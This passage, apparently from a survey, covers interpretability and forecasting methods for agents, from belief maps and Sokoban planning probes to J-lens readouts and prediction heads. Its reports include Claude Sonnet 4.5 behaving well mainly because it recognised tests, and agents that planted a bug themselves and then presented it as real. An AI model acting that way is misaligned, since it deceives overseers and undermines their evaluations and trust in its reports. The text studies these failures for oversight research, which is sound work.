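Their better argument is that a map shows what the agent will do, which may differ from what it learned to expect. They trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past experience. A record of what the second agent had learned to expect showed that it stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going bust on the next card. Dealing it new hands would show how often it went bust, but not that it had learned the wrong odds.

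### A belief map learned beside the values

Yau and colleagues call that record a belief map. For each action in each state, it lists how often the agent expects to take every action in every state from then on, with later visits discounted. Each entry is a general value function whose cumulant is 1 when the agent takes a particular action in a particular state and 0 otherwise.

The agent learns the map *H* alongside its Q-values. After each step from state *s* to state *s*′, it makes the update

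$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map that is 1 for the choice just made and 0 everywhere else, and *a*\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The update is the same as in Q-learning, but with a count of visits in place of the reward.

Suppose everything starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the agent takes the upper path to the reward of 2 twice. The Q-value for going up is then 0.5. The map for going up predicts 0.25 visits to the choice that earns 2, which gives the same value, 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. After much more practice on both paths, both actions have a value of 2, but their maps differ. The map for going up predicts one visit to the good ending of the upper path, and the map for going down predicts one visit to the good ending of the lower path.

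The match between map and value holds after every update. Let *R* list the reward for each choice, and let *H* · *R* be the sum of each expected number of visits times its reward. At the start, *H* and *Q* are both zero, so *H* · *R* = *Q*. If this is true before an update, then afterwards

$$H_{\text{new}}(s,a)\cdot R = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\,]$$

The right-hand side is the new Q-value, so the match survives the update. (The published proof drops the γ from one line, but the argument works once we restore it.)

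The proof requires tables that start at zero and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so Yau and colleagues had to add four states to blackjack for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, which start from random weights. The researchers still got maps that people could interpret when they tested networks on Cart Pole and a simulated taxi.

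The match is also a weaker check than it looks, because if we swapped the maps for going up and going down, each would still give a value of 2. The map is informative because the agent learns it from the same experience as the values, in the same steps. A developer who stored every step of a table-based agent's training in order could therefore decide later to build a map, and replay the steps to get exactly the one the agent would have learned during training.

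In the taxi simulation, the maps showed two distinct routes behind actions with Q-values of 7.71 and 7.08. Those values aren't tied, so the maps can be useful where the theorem doesn't apply. But the maps become very large. An environment with 1,000 state-action pairs needs a map of a million numbers. Yau and colleagues suggest predicting visits to a few named concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess. Those concepts would have to be chosen, which is the same problem Lin and colleagues faced in choosing cumulants for their embedded self-prediction model.

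### When the investigator can set goals and watch choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume that an investigator sees only an agent's actions, not its values or activations, but can give it any goal and see its first action. They prove that if the agent is good enough at enough goals, the investigator can use its choices to work out the probability of every transition in its environment.

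The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the door and press the button, and on the next step find the door open", or a choice between such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal ψ up to depth *n*, the agent π must satisfy the regret condition

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success can fall short of the best possible agent's. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem also requires a finite environment whose probabilities don't change and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state and choose without randomness.

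Suppose a warehouse door opens 70% of the time when a robot presses its button, but the investigator doesn't know this. The investigator gives the robot the goal of flashing either its green or red light, then pressing the button ten times, with the door opening at most *k* times if it flashed green or more than *k* times if it flashed red. The robot has to choose a light before it presses the button, so the colour shows which option it is attempting.

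| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

The investigator raises *k* until the robot switches from red to green. An optimal robot switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. The robot never has to press the button, because the investigator needs only its first action for each *k*. Ten presses give a coarse answer, since an optimal robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More presses narrow the range. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

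$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal with *m* presses has depth 2*m* + 1. For our door with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 with 50 presses and 0.007 with 5,000. Even an agent that usually fails gives an accurate estimate if it meets the condition for deep enough goals. The investigator recovers the environment's whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

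The investigator has to give the agent many different goals to recover the transition function. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a fixed policy for one goal is a list of 20 choices, which takes about 46 bits to write down. The transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities, too many to recover from a single list of choices.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal about the state it reaches immediately after its first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. If two buttons open the door equally often, pressing either one is optimal, whether they work 10% or 90% of the time, so observing the agent's choices can't narrow down the probability.

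*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that see only part of the state. The door example shows why the limit is 1/2. A robot that flips a coin between red and green can succeed half the time whatever *k* is, which is at least half as often as the best possible robot. It therefore meets the condition with δ = 1/2, but its choices reveal nothing about the door. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be competent only at goals that offer a choice between two sequences, a far smaller set than the original theorem required.

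### Why this doesn't recover the agent's beliefs

The procedure recovers how the door behaves, which is easily mistaken for what the robot expects. Suppose the robot's network represents the chance of the door opening as 0.9, but its planner is biased against any plan that relies on doors. The two errors could cancel, so that the robot switches from red to green at 7, as a well-informed agent would. The procedure would then return 0.7, the door's actual chance of opening, even though the network represents it as 0.9.

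Conversely, a robot might represent the door accurately but plan so badly that it fails the regret condition, and the procedure could then miss knowledge that a probe would find. Richens and colleagues accept this, saying that their theorem establishes that a policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses it to plan. They make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

They also offer a version that does recover beliefs. It requires the agent to act nearly optimally according to its own world model, which may be wrong, and the same procedure then returns that model. But investigators now have to assume that the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it, which is much of what they wanted to find out.

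Richens and colleagues' experiment fits this second version better than the first. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and used a simpler form of the procedure to recover the transition probabilities. With 10,000 steps of training data, the average error was 0.034 for goals of depth up to 50. With only 500 steps it was 0.157, and raising the depth to 600 reduced it only to 0.155, because the agents' own information was poor. It is encouraging that the procedure worked reasonably well even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the regret condition. But these agents had an explicit transition model and planned with it, so the procedure recovered a model that the researchers knew was there. The experiment isn't evidence that an agent trained without a world model develops one.

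Richens and colleagues hope that people could use such procedures to oversee agents that understand an environment better than their supervisors do. The supervisors would first have to establish that the agent meets the regret condition, which is hard when nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do. Tests can put an upper limit on the agent's regret, because no agent succeeds more than 100% of the time. If the robot succeeds at a goal in half its trials, its δ for that goal is no more than about 0.5. But the robot would have to press the button thousands of times in these tests, and the supervisors could learn how often the door opens by counting, without extracting that knowledge from the robot.

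### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

An investigator with access to a network's activations can look directly for the agent's expectations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good, so planning ahead helps. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit world model. Earlier researchers had noticed that agents of this design play better when given extra time before moving, which suggests planning but could have other causes.

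The network has three layers, each with a block of 32 activations for every square of the 8 × 8 board. It updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent plans, it would represent two things about each square:

- the direction from which it will next step onto the square, if it ever does;
- the direction in which it will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

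The researchers let the agent play 3,000 episodes, labelled every square with what happened there later, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the agent's activations. The probe for a square used only that square's 32 activations and had just 160 parameters, so it could do little planning of its own. It did far better than a probe that received the board instead of the activations. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations improved the predictions very little, so the agent appears to store this information square by square.

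The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some examples, the agent started on an obvious route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans matched its later actions more closely.

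To test whether the agent used these plans, they built puzzles with a short solution and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the right move to those at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random directions of similar size. The table gives the success rates over 200 puzzles of each kind.

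| Layer | Agent's own route: probe | Agent's own route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the agent's own route are strong in every layer, while those for the box are convincing in layer 3 but less so in layer 1. The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent leave it.

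Richens and colleagues object that tests of this kind risk circular reasoning, because an agent that adapts sensibly when someone edits its representation of the world must already have a causal world model. The objection has some force against a researcher who assumes the agent will respond sensibly. Bush and colleagues measured the response, and the agent could have ignored the edit or become confused, as it usually did with random directions.

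Their evidence is weaker on whether the agent evaluates its plans, which they count as a necessary part of planning. It consists mainly of examples in which the agent replaced a bad route with a better one. They add that plans became readable at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra time. They also report signs of planning in an agent with a different network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but say it remains unknown whether agents in general learn to plan. They note that Jenner and colleagues (2024) had found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, but had not tested for planning more broadly.

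### Language models that learn to plan

Sokoban suits this method unusually well because the network's activations are laid out like the board, whereas a language model's are not. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 on written plans for two standard planning problems: Blocksworld, in which an arm stacks blocks into a required order, and a simplified delivery problem with aeroplanes and packages. The models that wrote plans without spelling out the intermediate states solved nearly all new problems of the same size.

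Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random point, added every possible next action in turn, and trained probes to tell which actions were valid. In Blocksworld, for instance, the arm can't pick up a block while it is holding another. From the middle layers onwards, the probes were almost perfect. Probes for facts about the current state could tell whether the arm was empty, but were poor at telling which block was on which. A model that stacks blocks correctly must be keeping track of this somehow. The probes may have had too few positive examples to learn from, as Emami and colleagues suggest, or the model may hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

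They also looked for the same knowledge in the models' outputs by checking whether a model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. Models trained on random sequences of valid actions passed this test for about 81% of plans, and models trained on random sequences that never returned to an earlier state passed for about 29%. Models trained on efficient plans written by a conventional planning program passed for only about 9%, even though the probes showed that these models too separated valid from invalid actions.

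This low figure doesn't mean that the models failed to learn the rules. A model trained only on good plans learns to give almost no probability to a pointless move, whether or not the rules allow it. An investigator who sees only the probabilities therefore can't tell whether the model has learned that a move is illegal or just pointless. The procedure of Richens and colleagues avoids this problem by changing the goal so that a pointless move becomes useful. But it requires an agent that pursues new goals competently, and these planners did poorly on unfamiliar problems. When Emami and colleagues gave them six to ten blocks instead of three to five, the models trained on plain random sequences solved none of the problems. Those trained on efficient plans solved 59% with six blocks and 6% with ten.

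The validity probes still worked well on the larger problems, even in the models that solved none of them, so those models contained information about valid actions but couldn't use it to solve the problems. Emami and colleagues didn't edit the activations to see whether the plans changed, so their study doesn't show how much the models rely on this information when they succeed.

### When knowledge has to be designed in

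Yau and colleagues say that someone must collect an agent's expectations while it is training. This is nearly right for an agent that consists only of a table of values. An investigator can use the table to work out what the agent will do, but can't recover what it learned to expect unless someone kept a belief map or a full record of its training.

The claim doesn't carry over to neural networks, which compute much more than they output. The Sokoban probes recovered where an agent would go and where its boxes would end up, though it wasn't trained to report either. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Yau and colleagues deliberately set internal computations aside. But an owner with the network's weights has no reason to assume its expectations are lost.

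Many owners don't have the weights. A company that rents its robots may get only a control panel, so what it can learn depends on which goals the panel accepts. If the robot carries out complicated either-or instructions well, its choices could reveal how the doors and aisles behave. If the panel has only a "go to the dock" button, an investigator can't give the robot those instructions, and the company can see the robot's predictions only if the robot outputs them.

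Access to an agent's activations isn't enough to make its knowledge queryable. Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts the agent might use, then collect thousands of episodes to train their probes. Richens and colleagues point out that such probes may need retraining whenever the agent or its environment changes. An agent with built-in predictions can keep updating them without a researcher's help.

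## How mechanistic interpretability reads language models

A language model keeps a list of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of text, much as the Sokoban agent had a block of activations for each square of its board. Each layer uses this list and adds to its values, and after the last layer the model turns it into a score for every possible next token. Researchers can read the list partway through, or change it and see how the output changes.

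### Probes for a concept someone has labelled

A linear probe takes the residual stream *h* at one layer and returns the probability that a property is present:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers fit the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* to labelled examples. The probe may learn something else that correlates with the label, so they need to test it on examples of a different kind.

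Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test like this in 2025. They used 4,046 prompts to train probes to detect harmful user requests. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, wording designed to get around a model's safety training. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks absent from the training data. Linear probes on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 classified even these prompts almost perfectly.

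In the first version of the data, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and differed in small ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets, so the researchers removed these differences.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they missed

Someone has to think of a concept before training a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, only activations from a large amount of text. In its standard form, it turns an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*, then rebuilds the activation from them:

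$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. The directions in $W_d$ have a fixed length, since otherwise the network could reduce the second term by shrinking every strength and lengthening the directions to match. Suppose one solution has an error of 2.0 and strengths that add up to 5, and another has an error of 1.2 and strengths that add up to 14. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 2.5 and 2.6, so the sparser solution has the lower loss. Reducing λ to 0.05 changes the losses to 2.25 and 1.9, so the more accurate solution now has the lower loss.

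The output is a short list of active features for each token. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. The name is wrong if the feature is also active in unrelated text, or is inactive when the concept is clearly present. The second problem can result from "feature absorption", in which a specific feature is active instead of a general one in some cases that the general one should cover.

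If the features matched the model's own concepts, a probe that used only a few of them should ignore irrelevant quirks and work better on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues tested this with probes for harmful requests. A probe on a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even a linear probe did worse on the rebuilt activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent.

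The autoencoders did help the researchers find the bracket problem. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for misleading patterns and poor data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being misled several times by early gains that disappeared when they compared the autoencoders with a strong alternative.

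More basically, nobody has a list of a language model's true features against which to check the ones an autoencoder finds. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by making artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but the result is a good reason not to treat an autoencoder's features as a complete list of what a model knows.

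### Following a rhyme from prompt to tested claim

Features show what is active, but not how one feature leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these connections in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. This was the research in which swapping Texas for California changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. Their method has five steps:

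1. Train a replacement model, in which 30 million sparse features do the work of the original's neurons.
2. Run one prompt through it, copying the original's attention patterns (which control how information moves between tokens) and adding error terms to make up any remaining difference.
3. Starting from one output token, work backwards and calculate how strongly each active feature affected later features and the output. This gives an attribution graph.
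4. Remove the weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Suppress or add groups of features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The researchers applied this to a rhyming couplet. The prompt gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the word "rabbit" backwards and found important features on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which raised the score for "rabbit" at the end. The researchers had expected Claude to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

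This was still a hypothesis about the replacement model. To test it in Claude itself, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", at each position in turn. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted comparisons, and suppressing them made Claude write a transition that led to "habit" instead.

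They then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and 70% of the time the line ended with the added word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the added feature overrode the rhyme. The 70% figure may be slightly too high, because one of the successes they print for "rabbit" ends with "hare".

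This is strong evidence that a representation formed at the line break can determine how the next line ends. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so it doesn't show that Claude always plans its rhymes. In the other poems, Claude may not have planned, or the replacement model may have had no feature for the planned word.

Lindsey and colleagues are careful about how much an intervention proves. Their technique holds activations in the earlier layers fixed, so some changes inside the network agree with the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes. The size of an edit also matters, because a model pushed far from its usual state may behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't. To make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms, they had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength.

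They also estimate that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. One known reason for the failures is that the method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. For example, when the model gives the opposite of "small" in French, the request for an antonym seems to work partly by changing where the model directs its attention, which the graph can't show.

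### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a simpler tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They make a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and calculate how the final layer changes, at that token and at later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

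$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix, and then by the matrix the model normally uses to score tokens, ranks the words the activation tends to make the model output. Because of the averaging, the list can include words the model could use to describe its current thinking but isn't about to output.

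For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it was not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. For the prompt "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. The lens also supported the finding about rhymes. Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "coming fight", and "fight" was already in the readout when the line began. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light".

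The researchers repeated such swaps on 50 questions that required an unspoken middle step. The answer changed as expected in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A harder test used the same swap for several questions. If "China" replaces "France", the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent should all change. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of countries worked best, and swaps of number words worked poorly.

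The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something that functions similarly, though they take no position on whether models have experiences. They propose that this is the "J-space", the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few word directions, usually no more than 25.

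Two tests of whether the J-space has a special role split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. In the first, the model thought of something, such as a sport, and then named it. In the second, it answered questions with an unstated intermediate step. The table shows how often a swap to another concept put the new item among the model's five most likely words in the first test, and how often it made the expected answer the most likely one in the second.

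| Test | Swap of word directions | Swap of part inside J-space | Swap of part outside J-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the item | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering through a middle step | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 6–7% of the variation in the first test and 10–15% in the second. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space readings fixed, the effect of the outside part fell from 5% to zero in the first test and from 28% to 6% in the second. The first result follows partly from how they defined the word directions, which was by their effect on what the model says. The second is more informative because the model never had to say the middle step.

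Another experiment shows how easily someone could misread the lens. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about equally often during each task, so its presence didn't show that the task depended on it.

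In the other experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the model's answer. A concept can therefore be missing from the readout even though the model is using the information.

The lens is also limited to concepts that have a one-token name. Its readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some from later layers make no sense either. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* explainer reproduces a small example on an open model.

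### Asking a second model to explain the first

A person still has to interpret a list of words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the oracle as a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Researchers insert the activations at placeholder positions in its prompt, add a question, and read the reply. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training oracles on a wide range of tasks so that they could answer questions unlike those in their training.

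This is the closest interpretability comes to an agent people can query. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was being tested or in real use. They presented the options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

But the oracle is a language model, and it can give a plausible answer that has nothing to do with the activations. A researcher can check for this by inserting activations from a different prompt and asking the same question. If the answer stays the same when it should change, it isn't based on the activations. The oracle can also fail to report something that the activations do contain, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* examines oracles that fail in this way on particular concepts. Vague answers are hard to test. *Confidence and Calibration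 of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites an evaluation on safety tasks in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check, partly because the oracles had not been trained to give calibrated answers.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a check on the explanations into training. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, so a description that leaves out something important should produce a poor copy. But because the reward is for an accurate copy, a description could contain a false statement and still help the second model rebuild the activation. Gurnee and colleagues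 warn that methods of this kind require much more compute than the J-lens and carry a greater risk of invented detail.

### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

After their results on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They didn't consider one bad result decisive, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results, and Smith's group thought a major advance should have produced more clear successes. They still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

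At the end of 2025, their team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead work on specific safety problems, measure progress on a practical task, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made them more accurate for a given number of active features. Looking back, it couldn't say what a given level of accuracy meant for understanding a model.

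The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), a member of the DeepMind team, presents this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a case where simple steering did better than more complex methods.

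One commenter on the post objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their theories. This is a fair argument against judging all research by its immediate uses. But sparse autoencoders also had a scientific problem, since improving scores on the usual measures had revealed little about whether the features were real. The J-lens offers some encouragement to both sides, because it came from a broad question about how models organise information and requires only one matrix per layer.

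### Questions about the present and questions about the future

All these methods work best for detecting whether a concept is active at a particular point. A researcher can label examples, compare readings with and without the concept, and change its activation to see whether the output changes accordingly. The methods are much less suited to a question such as "What does the agent expect to happen in the next hour?"

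Suppose an agent is booking a trip, and the J-lens shows "flight", "late" and "refund". The agent might expect the flight to be late, or it might be reading a policy about late flights. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their readout is an unordered collection of concepts and doesn't show how they relate. The readout also doesn't give the probability that the flight will be late or the period the forecast covers, whereas a general value function has to specify its signal, policy and time span.

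A researcher could train a probe on the agent's activations at the start of a booking, much as Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban, to estimate the probability that the agent will finish within an hour. But the probe might learn that bookings with five passengers usually take longer, even if the agent had formed no expectation about time. The forecast would be useful, but it wouldn't necessarily reflect what the agent expects.

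We also can't assume that an expectation exists before someone asks about it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the same passage after two different questions. When they asked it to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the readout. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while the model was still reading the passage. An agent might likewise form an expectation about the next hour only when someone asks for one.

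### From single answers to long runs

Most of this evidence concerns single answers. An attribution graph explains one output token, most of the J-lens swaps change a word or a short answer, and the DeepMind probes classified individual prompts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* states that most existing techniques struggle with agents, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues include some work on agents, using 27 long transcripts in which an agent had looked for software bugs, found none and planted one itself. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to continue from that point with a short progress report, and a grader scored each report from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The average score was 0.25.

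The researchers next trained Haiku on other unfinished agent tasks. They interrupted each task with a question, such as what the most honest course would be, and trained the model only on its written reflection. In the original test, its dishonesty score fell to 0.07 even though nobody asked it to reflect, and words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more common in the J-lens readouts. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22, while the untrained model stayed at 0.25. This is good evidence that the concepts caused most of the improvement. But the researchers measured a short report at the end of each run and read the activations only over the last 30 tokens of the prompt, so they didn't track how the agent's expectations changed as it worked.

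So far, activation oracles have also read only short stretches of a transcript. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the oracle used for comparison read activations from up to 2,048 tokens. A coding agent can exceed that by opening a single file. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes early experiments with "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders, which move away from studying one token at a time, but Anthropic asks readers to treat them like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

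Someone also has to decide which readings to look at. Gurnee and colleagues usually report on 25 layers. Reading that many layers at every token of a 100,000-token agent run would produce 2.5 million ranked lists of words.

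## Prediction heads for language-model agents

A developer could decide in advance what people will want to know about an agent and train an output to predict it, rather than search through millions of ranked lists. For a coding agent, people might want to know whether its tests will pass, or whether it will ask before doing something risky. The developer can take an ordinary pretrained language model and add prediction heads, which are outputs that each answer one fixed question about the future.

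### Three sources of a forecast

The most direct design attaches the head to the model's hidden state. At a chosen point in the run, the head takes the final layer's activations for the latest token and turns them into a probability, using the same formula as a linear probe. This probability is a forecast because each training label records something that happened later in the run. *HERAKLES* (2025) adds a slightly larger head to a language model to estimate the chance that an agent's low-level controller will reach a given goal. The head trains on the most recent attempts, so its estimates can keep up as the controller improves.

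An agent can also write its forecast as text. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) prompts an agent to write an action, then a whole number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that it will complete the task.

The third design is a separate model that reads what the agent has done. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes an encoder that compares a run in progress with a batch of successful and failed runs. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a model that writes a few sentences about where a run is heading. Its training examples are written from recorded runs. The writer of each example sees how the run ended and must phrase that outcome as a prediction, without ever describing a failing run as one that will succeed.

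| | Head on hidden state | Forecast in text | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws on | the agent's activations | whatever the agent can put into words | the transcript |
| Needs the agent's weights | yes | only for training | no |
| To add a question | train another head | change the prompt | retrain or change the prompt |
| Can affect the agent's actions | through shared training | also through the transcript, if the forecast stays in it | only if someone shows the agent the forecast |

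Reading an agent's activations is useful only if they contain information that the transcript doesn't. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) tests this for a probe that forecasts when an agent will need its memory, by comparing the probe with predictors that see only the text and basic facts about the run. Developers should make the same comparison for any new prediction head.

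### Training the head and the agent together

If the head and the agent train at the same time, their losses add up:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \sum_k \lambda_k L_k$$

Here $L_{\text{policy}}$ is the loss that trains the agent to act, $L_k$ is the loss for question *k*, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much that question counts. For a yes-or-no question with forecast *p* and outcome *o*, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

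$$L_k = -\,[\,o\log p + (1-o)\log(1-p)\,]$$

The developer has to decide whether the gradients of $L_k$, which training uses to adjust the weights, should reach the shared network or stop at the head. Suppose that for one shared weight the policy loss has a gradient of −0.4, so training would raise the weight, while a head's loss has a gradient of +1.5. With λ = 0.1, the total is −0.4 + 0.15 = −0.25, so the weight still rises, but more slowly. With λ = 0.3, the total is +0.05, so training lowers the weight and makes the agent slightly worse at its job. If the developer blocks the head's gradient, the total is −0.4 for any λ.

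A prediction head whose gradient is blocked from the rest of the network is a probe that trains alongside the agent. It can't disturb the policy, but it can use only information the network already represents in a form the head can decode. If the gradient isn't blocked, the network can learn to represent information that improves the head's predictions, and this change may help or harm the policy.

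Robotics has examples of both choices. *Wiring Matters* (2026) reports that a robot's ability to follow instructions collapsed in early experiments when the gradient from an added head's loss reached the shared network, so the researchers blocked that gradient. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning robotics contest entry, lets the gradient through. One of its heads forecasts success, completion and key-point distances 30 frames ahead, solely to make the network encode information about the future. The designer removes this head before the robot acts, so the robot's owner cannot query it.

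*HERAKLES* trains two versions of the same language model, one to choose goals and one to estimate success. The estimator can learn new representations without changing the policy, but it doesn't use the activations that produce the agent's choices.

### Forecasting a database migration

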